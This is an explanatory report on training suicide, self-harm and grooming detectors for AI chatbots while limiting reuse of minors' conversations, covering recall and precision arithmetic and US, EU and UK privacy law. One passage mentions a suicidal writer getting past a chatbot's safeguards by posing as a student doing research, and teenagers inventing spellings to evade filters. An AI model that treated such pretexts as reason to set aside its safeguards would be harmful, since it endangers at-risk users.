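# Improving self-harm and abuse detectors without reusing minors' conversations

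## What do these detectors do, and what do they need data for?

AI chatbots and messaging services run detectors, which are models that engineers usually call classifiers. A detector scores how likely a message or a whole conversation is to show a given risk, such as suicidal thoughts or grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse the child. Depending on the score, the service may show a helpline number, pass the conversation to a human reviewer or alert a parent.

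Many chatbot users are young. In a survey by the Youth AI Safety Institute, 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot, and 40% mentioned OpenAI's ChatGPT (*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, 2026). In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) estimated that up to one in eight US adolescents turn to chatbots for support that mental health services do not give them.

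Minors' own conversations would be the most useful data for improving a detector meant to protect them, because they show what a frightened fourteen-year-old types and how it differs from a joke or a homework question. They are also among the most sensitive records a company can hold, and privacy law limits what companies can use them for and how long they can keep them. Can detectors improve if companies neither keep minors' conversations nor train on them? If detection suffers, how many more children at risk would go unnoticed?

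### From message to response

Anthropic described the simplest arrangement in December 2025, for its chatbot Claude. A small AI model scans active conversations on Claude.ai for signs that the user may be thinking about suicide or self-harm. When it finds them, a banner points the user to a helpline or a trained person to chat with. The contacts come from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of checked helplines in more than 170 countries. According to Anthropic's published protocol, the banner also appears when a user asks how to help somebody else in distress, or when fiction centres on suicide. A novelist who gets the banner by mistake loses only a second or two, so Anthropic can flag conversations widely.

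A detector usually turns the text of a conversation into a score, say between 0 and 1, and the company sets a threshold above which a conversation triggers a response. One detector can trigger several responses, with a low threshold for showing a banner and a high one for messaging a user's parents. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the flag and the response, but don't give scores or thresholds.

A mistaken alert to a parent does more damage than a mistaken banner. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that a parent can link an account to a teenager's. If the automated system detects signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case before any alert is sent. If they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone alert, unless the parents have opted out. OpenAI expects some false alarms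 but considers them better than staying silent. Parents cannot read the conversations, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*.

OpenAI has since extended the scheme twice. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar process for adults. The user names a friend or relative in advance, reviewers aim to look at each flag in under an hour, and the notice contains no chat details. In August 2026, OpenAI added parental notices about eating disorders as part of the product announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

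Other companies use their detectors differently. According to Saltz and Leibowicz's early 2026 comparison, Google's Gemini stops and offers crisis resources when a prompt very probably concerns self-harm. Meta gives outside developers a ready-made detector, Llama Guard, and lets them decide what happens after a flag. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly with a human helper. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI described a separate team that reviews threats against other people and can ban accounts.

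Outside testers have found the parental alerts unreliable. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, had adults pose as teenagers and discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and none of these conversations triggered an alert. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that some of the conversations ran for an hour, and that all four alerts the testers did receive came from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later disclosed that the system can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, but Fowler reported failures well beyond that window.

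When a case is missed, outsiders can see that no alert came but not why. The detector may have scored the conversation too low, the company may have set the threshold too high, a reviewer may have judged the distress not acute, or the system may not yet have been running. More training data would help with the first problem but do little for the others, so a missed case doesn't by itself show that the company needs to collect more conversations.

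### Recall, precision and prevalence

Recall is the share of at-risk cases that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly at risk. The false-positive rate is the share of cases not at risk that the detector flags anyway. Prevalence is the share of all users or conversations that are at risk, so it describes the population rather than the detector. Recall, prevalence and the false-positive rate together determine precision.

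Take a service with 1,000,000 weekly users and a prevalence of 0.15%. Suppose that its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. One week then looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

The detector finds 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk and misses 150. It also flags 9,985 people who are in no danger, so precision is 1,350 divided by 11,335, or about 12%. In general:

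precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Safe users outnumber the others by more than 600 to one, so a detector that is right about 99% of safe users is still wrong about seven flags in eight. In a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI compares its task to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

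In this example, each percentage point of recall corresponds to 15 at-risk users a week, so a privacy technique that lowered recall from 90% to 85% would leave another 75 unflagged. False positives matter too. If the false-positive rate fell to 0.1%, false flags would drop to about 1,000 and precision would rise to about 57%, with no change in the number of at-risk users found. The example's 12% precision may be tolerable for showing a banner. But most alerts to parents would be false alarms unless reviewers filtered the flags first, and reviewers are scarce. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that cannot keep up. At the rates in the example, a service with a billion weekly users would produce more than 11 million flags a week.

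In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) or intent. The share of users who show any sign is probably higher than 0.15%, because that figure leaves out implicit indicators.

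OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the result considerably. A company also cannot count conversations it fails to recognise, so those a detector misses are likely to lower the prevalence estimate as well as recall. If the prevalence in the example were halved to 0.075%, the same detector would have a precision of about 6%, and each additional percentage point of recall would identify seven or eight more people. If the prevalence were doubled, precision would be about 21% and each additional point would identify 30 more people.

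The estimate also covers users of all ages, and teenagers may well differ. Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that OpenAI had released its first report on teen use. A better figure for teenagers would change the counts above but not the method. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and the Youth AI Safety Institute cites a company claim of over a billion by September. If the 0.15% rate still held, a billion users would mean about 1.5 million people a week.

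In the example, a person counts as "truly at risk" if a qualified reader who had read the whole conversation would say that it shows suicidal thoughts or intent. A detector can match that judgement, but it can't predict a death. The example relies on a reader's judgement because nobody can predict with any certainty who will attempt suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide within a couple of years.

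### Why indirect and teenage language is hard

Detectors need more than a list of phrases because people in danger don't always say so plainly. Saltz and Leibowicz separate explicit statements from implicit signals, which are harder to detect. According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, the wish to die can arise when a person feels both a burden to others and cut off from them. Someone in that state may never mention death and write only that everyone would have an easier time without them around. Clinicians interpret such remarks alongside what they know of the person's life, especially any earlier attempts or self-harm, which are the strongest predictors. Most AI systems have no access to that history.

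The meaning of a message can also depend on what came before it. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI explained that a request may look ordinary by itself but quite different after earlier signs of distress, even if those signs appeared in another conversation. Risk can rise and fall within one session. Some users also hide what they mean. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a writer who, while actively suicidal, got past a chatbot's safeguards by posing as a student doing research. A detector that checks one message at a time cannot distinguish that writer from a real student.

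Teenagers' writing poses further difficulties. They exaggerate, so talk of dying may be about an embarrassing photograph, but they can also mention something serious in the same joking tone. They use words that adults don't, and sometimes invent spellings to get past filters. A detector trained mostly on adults' writing can therefore flag jokes and give low scores to disguised distress. How much recall it loses has to be measured, and neither company's descriptions of its system include recall figures for teenagers or anyone else.

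Detectors also become outdated, because slang changes after training and users learn which words bring up a banner. Product changes have a similar effect. A voice feature adds transcribed speech, which reads differently from typed text, and a memory feature lets people refer to things they said weeks ago. The company may also decide to detect something new, as OpenAI did with eating disorders, and then the old examples do not cover the task at all. Anthropic states in its protocol that it regularly evaluates and updates its detection systems, but it gives no rate of decline, so we cannot tell from the protocol how often a detector needs new conversations, or how many.

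### Four uses of data

"The detector needs data" can mean four different things, and they call for different amounts of data, kept for different lengths of time.

The first use is scoring a live conversation. The detector has to read what the user is writing, usually along with earlier messages. This use serves the person who wrote the words, and in principle the service could discard the text as soon as the response was complete. But to catch risk that builds up across several conversations, the service has to keep some information from earlier ones. OpenAI has a model write short factual notes, called safety summaries, which the company keeps for a limited time and uses only when they bear on a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's internal tests, on conversations written to resemble high-risk situations, its updates for recognising context across conversations improved safe responses by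 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. This improvement came from keeping information about the user for longer and did not require training on that user's words.

To train a detector, engineers run the model on many conversations, each with a label such as "at risk" or "not at risk", and adjust it until its scores match the labels. At-risk examples are hard to collect because they are rare. At a prevalence of 0.15%, a company that wanted 10,000 of them from a random sample would have to search the conversations of about 6.7 million users. Taking examples from conversations the current detector has already flagged would be easier, but that collection would contain the kinds of distress the detector already catches and leave out the 150 people a week it misses, whose conversations would improve it most.

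Setting the threshold takes less data than training, but the data have to resemble real traffic. If a lower threshold raised recall in the example from 90% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%, the service would find 75 more people a week but raise 9,985 more false flags, or 133 for each extra person found. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the service responds to a flag. Estimating it requires data on how ordinary users score, including novelists, worried friends and students writing essays on *Romeo and Juliet*, which a collection made up only of crisis conversations cannot provide.

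Testing a detector requires conversations that were not used in training and have labels that people trust. Testing is the only way to measure recall, but missed cases are very hard to find. In the example, 150 of the 988,665 unflagged users are at risk, so a reviewer who picked unflagged users at random would read about 6,600 people's conversations for each missed case.

Companies get round this partly by writing their own tests. Anthropic writes artificial messages that are clearly concerning, harmless or ambiguous, and also uses real conversations that users have chosen to share through a feedback button. OpenAI deliberately picks hard cases, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The published results measure how well the chatbot replies, though they are easy to misread as the detector's recall. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately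 to 98.6% of clearly risky single messages and in 86% of longer test conversations. OpenAI reported a score of 91% for GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult self-harm conversations. A chatbot can reply well to a message that the separate detector did not flag, or reply badly to one that it did. The 90% and the 1% in the example are therefore assumptions, chosen to illustrate the arithmetic.

Live scoring is the only one of the four that is clearly part of serving the user. Training, setting thresholds and testing on conversations the company holds to serve the user are secondary uses, meaning uses beyond the original purpose. They are subject to purpose limitation, the rule that personal data collected for one purpose may not be used for another that is incompatible or unauthorised.

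### Delete it, do not reuse it, do not reveal it

People who ask a company to "protect" a child's conversation may want any of three things. They may want the company to delete the conversation once it is no longer needed to help the child. They may want the company not to reuse it, whether or not a copy exists. Or they may want an assurance that no model trained on it will ever reveal its contents.

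The last demand applies differently to a detector than to a chatbot, which could repeat a passage from its training data. A detector outputs only a score, but models sometimes score the examples they trained on with unusual confidence, and an outsider with enough access may be able to use this to work out that a particular conversation was in the training data. For a self-harm detector that would be a serious leak, because being among the at-risk examples implies that the writer had expressed suicidal thoughts.

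Three techniques that sound equally protective meet different requirements. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a result would be almost as likely without any one person's data. Federated learning trains a shared model by sending it to where the data are stored and collecting only the model updates. Synthetic data are conversations written by a model or by people playing roles, and they are "unseeded" if no real conversations guided the writing.

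| Practice | Deletes the conversation? | Avoids reuse? | Stops the detector revealing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on conversations, then delete them | Yes, afterwards | No | No guarantee |
| Keep conversations for safety review, never train on them | No | Yes, as regards training | Yes |
| Train with differential privacy | Not by itself | No | Within a stated limit |
| Train by federated learning | No, the data stay where they are | No | Not by itself |
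| Train on unseeded synthetic data | Leaves no training reason to keep it | Yes | Yes |

The first row is the most likely to mislead, because a company can truthfully announce that it deletes teenagers' conversations after a month while a detector trained on them stays in service for years. In the second row, the model is not trained on the conversations, but the company still keeps them, so a hacker could steal them or a court could demand them.

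Existing controls are just as limited. Parents with linked accounts can opt their teenager out of model training, which addresses reuse but not retention. OpenAI's wording covers improvements to the "models powering ChatGPT", and it is unclear whether that includes a separate safety detector. The time limit on safety summaries concerns retention, and it raises the question of whether any rule for deleting a conversation should also require deleting notes about it.

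All three demands also assume that the company knows which conversations belong to minors. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be 18 or over, flags those who mention being younger, and closes accounts it confirms belong to minors. OpenAI estimates age from how a person uses the account. Over a week, Fowler's colleagues sent ChatGPT about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. They wrote about puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to its teen mode, so a promise never to train on minors' conversations would not have covered them.

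## What do United States rules forbid, and what do they allow for safety?

In the United States, the rules for a minor's chatbot conversations depend on the child's age and home state. A federal rule protects children under 13, while teenagers rely on state law. California's Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, limits what companies may do with minors' conversations and requires them to keep some.

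### What Adam's Law lets companies do with a conversation

Adam's Law covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as chatbots that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft, gives ChatGPT and Gemini as examples. Services that only carry messages between people fall outside the definition, so Adam's Law does not limit how a messaging app trains a grooming detector.

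Companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong explain that when a chatbot runs as an app, the device's operating system will usually send a signal placing the user in one of four age brackets. This should work better than guessing age from a user's writing, though it will not help when a child borrows a parent's phone. A company that excludes minors altogether is exempt from most of the law.

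The main duties begin on 1 July 2027. From then on, a company may not sell personal information that it gathers from a child through the chatbot. It also may not use or share that information "for any purpose beyond what is necessary" to do one of three things:

- provide or maintain a product or service that the child requested
- "protect user safety, security, or service integrity"
- comply with the law or defend legal claims

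The wording comes from the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces. Scoring a live conversation for signs of suicide risk clearly fits this wording, because it protects the child who is typing. By default, a company must switch off the chatbot's memory of a child's earlier conversations. But the law does not count information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" as memory, so a company may carry that information from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's short safety summaries would probably qualify.

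Retraining a detector is a harder case, because the law does not mention training.

### Is retraining a detector "necessary" for safety?

A company that wanted to retrain could point out that the law refers to "user safety" in general, not only the safety of the child who wrote the words, so one child's conversation could arguably be used to protect another. Other duties in the law also depend on good detection. When a company determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. A detector that does not understand teenagers will miss many of these threats. Because slang changes, a company may need new conversations just to keep its detector from getting worse.

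The law's history offers this company some support. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked legislators to prohibit training on children's conversations, but the final text contains no such ban. Legislators had a model for one in an earlier bill, AB 1064. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a 2025 version of that bill would have barred developers from knowingly or recklessly training chatbots for children on children's personal information. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, but his stated objection was that it might keep minors off chatbots entirely.

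The argument against retraining on minors' conversations depends on the word "necessary". If a company can reach the same recall with synthetic conversations, or with messages that families have agreed to share, then it does not need other minors' conversations. The law makes no exception for using them even if they are cheaper or more convenient.

Changes to the bill also support this stricter interpretation. The June 2026 draft barred any use of a child's data that the bill did not expressly authorise. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill authorised no uses, which made the provision a blanket ban. The final version fixes that by authorising three purposes, but they do not include research or product improvement. The June draft also directed companies to consider "empirical data from actual use" when assessing risks to children. The final version drops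 that phrase and lets companies use public benchmarks, though they must explain their choice if they use nothing else. A company can therefore no longer argue that the risk assessment requires it to study real conversations.

The stricter interpretation seems more convincing because the word "necessary" is in the text that legislators passed. The missing ban is weak evidence, since legislators may ignore an advocacy group's request for many reasons. The stricter interpretation could still allow retraining, depending on how much worse a detector performs without minors' conversations.

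In the earlier example of a service with a million weekly users, a fall in recall from 90% to 85% left another 75 at-risk people a week unflagged. If relying on substitutes caused the same fall, the company would have a strong case that it needs minors' conversations. If recall with substitutes were 89.5%, the detector would miss only seven or eight more people a week, and a prosecutor could reply that the company should first try to close the gap by other means.

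To know which situation it is in, a company would have to train both detectors and compare them, which already involves training on minors' conversations. It could avoid this circular problem by running a small study with conversations that families have agreed to share. It would also need real conversations to test the detectors, since a synthetic test may overstate the accuracy of a detector trained on synthetic conversations. Necessity is therefore a stronger argument for using real conversations to test a detector than to train it, and testing usually takes far fewer of them.

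Adam's Law may also allow the use of de-identified conversations, because it takes its definition of personal information from California's general privacy act, which excludes de-identified data. But removing names would not be enough, since a teenager's account of a bad week at school can identify its author even without names.

No court has yet interpreted these provisions, and misreading them could lead to large penalties. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. For a training set with conversations from 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million for a negligent violation and $150 million for an intentional one.

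Adam's Law lets families sue if a company violates its crisis-response duties and their child suffers actual harm, but not over how the company used the child's data. Families are also much more likely to find out that an alert never came than prosecutors are to find out what data a company trained on. Companies therefore probably fear missing a case more than overusing data, although independent auditors will eventually check whether they follow the data rules.

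### The conversations that companies must keep

Adam's Law requires companies to preserve some of the most sensitive conversations for at least three years, and sets no maximum. The duty applies once a company has notified a parent of a credible and imminent threat, or once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed based on conversations with the chatbot. The company must then keep any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it, in an exportable form, and may not delete the child's account in the meantime.

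A company that finds an imminent threat can connect the child directly to a crisis line without notifying a parent. The duty to preserve records refers to cases where the company "has provided notice", so a company that chose the crisis line could argue that it has no records to preserve unless it later learns of a death or serious injury. If so, the preserved conversations would come mostly from teenagers with linked parental accounts, who may differ from teenagers whose parents don't know that they use a chatbot.

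Permission to preserve a conversation does not include permission to train a detector on it. The general limit still applies, so the company would have to show that training is necessary for user safety, as it would for any other conversation. The provision does not state a purpose for the preserved records, but its details suggest that legislators were thinking of evidence. Companies must keep the records in an exportable form, and the same section preserves parents' right to request their child's data.

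In practice, the duty still makes reuse more tempting. A company that wants to train on old conversations ordinarily has to justify both keeping and using them. Here the law already requires the company to keep them, so it would have a growing collection of conversations involving confirmed or suspected crises.

That collection would be less useful for training than it sounds, because most of it would be cases the detector had already flagged. The exceptions would be conversations the detector missed and the company learned about from a grieving family or a lawsuit. Engineers could test whether each new version of the detector flags them. These cases would be few and severe, though, so recall measured on them would not show how well the detector catches the quieter distress that makes up most of the problem.

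The June draft, by contrast, would have put children in an "ephemeral mode" by default, with the company permanently deleting conversation histories, logs and personal inputs within 48 hours. A parent could have switched this off by agreeing to persistent memory. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed making ephemeral mode the default for every child on every kind of companion chatbot.

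Ephemeral mode would have protected children from hackers and prying employees, but it would have left companies with almost nothing to train on. It would also have erased signs of distress that build up over weeks, and evidence a family might want after a death. The final law drops the 48-hour rule. Its default setting stops the chatbot from using earlier conversations but does not require the company to delete them.

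### Children under 13

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) protects children under 13. It applies to online services aimed at children, and to other online services whose operators actually know that a user is under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, writes the detailed rule. It generally requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect, use or disclose a child's personal information, including conversations linked to the child's account.

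General-purpose services have often avoided COPPA by banning young children in their terms without checking closely who signs up. California's age signal could make that harder. Eichen and Leong note that, under state law, a developer who receives the signal has actual knowledge of the user's age range. That rule does not bind the FTC, but a company that received a signal that a user was under 13 would struggle to convince the agency that it did not know.

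The FTC amended its rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A company may keep a child's personal information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purpose for which it collected the information, and never indefinitely. It must also publish a written policy that sets out why it collects and needs to keep children's data, and when it will delete the data.

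These limits leave some room for training a detector. A company could list "improving our self-harm detector" among its purposes, ask parents to agree and set a deletion date. It could not keep children's conversations for years in case they proved useful. If it collected conversations to answer homework questions and later decided to train a detector on them, it would need new consent from parents, because that would be a material change in how it uses the data.

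A company must let parents agree to the collection and use of their child's data without agreeing to its disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. When the FTC published the amendments, it said that disclosing children's data to train or develop AI is not integral, so companies need separate parental consent for it.

This comment does not apply to a company that trains its own detector on its own servers, because it discloses nothing to a third party. The company still needs ordinary parental consent, and the retention limit still applies. An outside contractor that labels conversations for the company's detector, and does nothing else with them, may count as providing support for the company's internal operations. But if the contractor also used the conversations to improve a detector that it sells to others, it would be a third party and parents would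 have to consent separately. The same would apply if several companies pooled their conversations to train a shared detector.

COPPA has a narrow exception for child safety. A company may collect the names and online contact details of a child and parent without prior consent when it needs them to protect the child. Those details would help the company reach a parent in an emergency, but the exception does not cover the conversation itself. COPPA also has no counterpart to the broad "user safety" purpose in Adam's Law.

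For a ten-year-old in California, a company would have to satisfy both COPPA and Adam's Law, and a safety justification that satisfied Adam's Law would not replace parental consent under COPPA. The laws probably don't conflict over the three-year rule, because COPPA allows a company to keep data for a specific purpose until a fixed date, and Adam's Law does not require anyone to violate federal law.

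### The Alexa case and orders to delete models

In May 2023, the FTC and the Department of Justice accused Amazon of violating COPPA with Alexa, its voice assistant. According to the complaint, Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, partly to improve Alexa's speech recognition, and sometimes kept the written transcripts after parents asked it to delete recordings. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million and change its practices.

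The FTC pointed out that children speak differently from adults, which made their recordings valuable for training Alexa to understand them. A company could similarly argue that its self-harm detector needs teenagers' messages because teenagers write differently from adults. The Alexa case suggests that the FTC will not accept this as a reason to keep data without limit.

The case is less informative about companies that behaved better, because Amazon was accused of keeping recordings indefinitely and failing to honour parents' requests. Amazon settled, so no court decided whether a company may keep children's recordings for a limited period, such as six months, with parents' informed consent. The FTC might also view a suicide detector more sympathetically than a voice assistant, but the retention rule has no exception for products with a worthy purpose.

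The settlement barred Amazon from using recordings to create or improve its models after parents asked for their deletion, but it did not require Amazon to destroy the speech models it had already trained. The FTC has gone further in other cases. In 2022, it settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected data from young children without proper parental consent. WW had to delete the data and destroy any algorithms it had developed from them. In 2023, the FTC obtained a similar order against Edmodo, an online classroom platform.

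Orders like these prevent a company from deleting the conversations but keeping the detector it trained on them. Users can do without a diet app's recommendations for a few months, but deleting a self-harm detector immediately could be dangerous, because at-risk teenagers would go unflagged until the company had a replacement. A regulator could allow time for retraining, and a careful company would keep an older version that was not trained on the disputed data. Companies also have good reason to record which conversations they used to train each model. Without such records, a company that had improperly used a few hundred children's conversations might be unable to show that any of its detectors was trained without them.

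### States that require detection and restrict inference

Eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). Many of these laws require companies to look for suicidal users. An early example is the California Legislature's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. Under SB 243, a companion chatbot may not engage with users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts.

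SB 243 also requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The phrase appears alongside the duty to send yearly figures to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which Adam's Law leaves in place. Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains that several other states use similar wording in their detection duties. Connecticut instead requires companies to use "clinical best practices and expertise" when they respond.

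None of this specifies what evidence would be enough for engineers to act on. Hanson knows of no method for predicting suicidal intent outside clinics that is both highly accurate and usable at scale. Researchers have tried sending people short surveys throughout the day, but these work only if people keep answering honestly. Hanson also describes a test in which a user mentioned wondering about death lately, without any thought of how or when. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical remark and offered no crisis resources.

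A company could try to meet the standard by having clinicians label a set of test conversations and publishing how many the detector caught. The results would be informative about teenagers only if those conversations resembled what teenagers write. The duty therefore increases the pressure to collect minors' data, though companies don't have to take it from their own users and could instead get the evidence from a university study with consenting teenagers.

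Other laws restrict the inferences that detectors make. A high score for suicidal thoughts is a conclusion about a person's mental health, even if they never mentioned a diagnosis. Hanson warns that such conclusions count as protected health data under Washington's My Health My Data Act and Connecticut's privacy act. In the Washington act, "collecting" health data includes inferring it. A company may collect health data only with the person's consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide a product or service the person requested.

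Washington therefore seems to require detection in one law and restrict it in another. Its new chatbot law, HB 2225, and Oregon's SB 1546 both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Oregon's law extends detection to self-harm "intent", which Hanson thinks will force companies to infer even more from indirect signals.

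The conflict is probably manageable for live detection. Courts generally try to interpret two laws so that a company can obey both. If a company must look for suicidal users to run a chatbot legally, it can plausibly argue that looking for them is necessary to provide the chatbot the user asked for.

That argument does not extend to training. A user who opens a chatbot requests a conversation, and perhaps by implication a safe one, but does not request a better detector for future users. A duty to detect suicidal thoughts also does not oblige a company to train on the conversations in which it finds them. In Washington, a company would therefore probably need consent to train on inferred health data, and Vermont's H 814, which Hanson also discusses, would let people withdraw their consent. California's "user safety" purpose gives companies more latitude.

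Washington families also have more ways to sue. They can bring private claims under the chatbot law, and under the health-data act by way of the state's consumer-protection law. A company there could be sued both for missing a child in crisis and for misusing data to improve its detection of such crises. Hanson wants legislators to create safe harbours, which would assure companies that they are not liable if they follow the rules in good faith.

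More state laws are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. One of them, Michigan's SB 760, which has passed one chamber, would restrict training. If other states followed Michigan, a company might be able to retrain its detector on a conversation from Los Angeles but not on an identical one from Detroit.

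### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace this patchwork with national rules, but the House and Senate disagree about what those rules should be. On 29 June 2026, the House passed a package known as the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Among other things, the package would restrict minors' use of disappearing messages and require chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

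The House sought to restrict disappearing messages because it saw them as a danger to children, while California's abandoned 48-hour rule came from legislators who considered automatic deletion a way to protect them. Both concerns are reasonable, because deletion keeps a child's confessions away from companies and hackers but also destroys evidence of grooming.

A Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act on 5 August and sent it to the floor (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). It was one of four children's bills the committee advanced that day, and the four also address harms from AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The Senate version, unlike the House's, would impose a "duty of care" requiring platforms to design their products with children's safety as a primary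 consideration. This general duty could strengthen a company's argument that it needs better detectors, but it would not determine whose conversations the company may train them on.

For detectors, the most important question may be whether a federal law would override the state ones. Many Senate Republicans and technology companies want language that would block state AI laws, but the House package does not include it. The package's supporters describe it as a minimum that states can exceed, but a coalition of 44 state attorneys general warned that it could limit their power to enforce stronger protections. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills that has not passed both chambers by then will lapse.

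## What do European and British rules forbid, and what do they allow for safety?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any company that offers a service to people in the EU, wherever it is based. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU and amended it in 2025. The EU version has nothing like the "user safety" purpose in Adam's Law, though the British amendments come fairly close.

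### Is retraining compatible with the original purpose?

Purpose limitation appears in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, which also requires a company's purposes to be specified, explicit and legitimate. Funta and Kohlenz (2026) point out that the rule is not an absolute ban on new uses. If the person has not consented to the new use and no law authorises it, Article 6(4) tells the company to consider five factors:

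- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data
- the possible consequences for the person
- the safeguards, such as encryption

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that she has been hurting herself. The detector flags the conversation and the chatbot shows her a helpline number. The company then wants to keep the conversation for a year and retrain the detector on it.

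The two purposes are fairly closely linked, because the company scanned her words to keep her safe and retraining the detector would serve the same aim for other people. Using the conversation for advertising would be much harder to defend.

The context counts against the company. She was confiding in something that talks like a friend and probably did not imagine a contractor reading and labelling her words months later. A line in a privacy notice would help only a little, because few 15-year-olds read them.

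The nature of the data counts even more strongly against reuse. The writer is a child, and Article 6(4) requires companies to consider whether the data belong to the specially protected categories in Article 9, which include health data.

The consequences are mixed. A better detector might help her if she keeps using the chatbot, but it would mostly help strangers. She would bear the risk that an employee recognises her or a hacker publishes the conversation, which is unlikely but could be devastating. Teenagers who hear about the practice might also stop confiding in the chatbot, leaving fewer disclosures for the detector to find.

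Safeguards are the one factor the company can still improve. It could strip out names and places, let only a few trained people see the text, and delete it after a month instead of a year.

The GDPR doesn't specify how much weight each factor gets. Keeping the full conversation for a year with no special precautions would probably fail. A company would have a reasonable case if it kept a stripped-down version for a few weeks, told users plainly and let them refuse. Here too, the case would be stronger for testing a detector than for training one.

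A company could try to avoid the compatibility test by telling users from the start that it will use their conversations to improve its self-harm detector. Retraining would then be an original purpose. The company would have to be specific, because "improving our services" is too vague for a teenager to understand how their conversations will be used.

Even a compatible use needs a legal basis. Thomas Helbing writes in *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* that the compatibility test does not supply one. Recital 50, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, suggests that a compatible use can rely on the basis that allowed the original collection, so lawyers disagree about whether a company needs a new one.

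Under Recital 50, reporting possible crimes to the authorities in individual cases is also a legitimate interest, according to ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*. A company that finds an adult grooming a child can therefore justify sending that conversation to the police much more easily than training a grooming detector on it.

### Why health data need a separate ground

Article 9 prohibits companies from processing health data and several other kinds of sensitive data unless one of ten exceptions applies. A company that passes the compatibility test must still satisfy Article 9.

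A disclosure of self-harm is clearly health data. Vaguer remarks and high detector scores probably are too, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data count as sensitive even if they reveal something sensitive only by inference.

In a 2023 case about Meta, the court went further and ruled that if a company collects a batch of data that it cannot separate, one sensitive item brings the whole batch under Article 9. This makes it harder to set a detector's threshold, which requires a sample of ordinary traffic. At a prevalence of 0.15%, a random sample of 10,000 users would include about 15 with signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the company could not know which ones without examining all 10,000.

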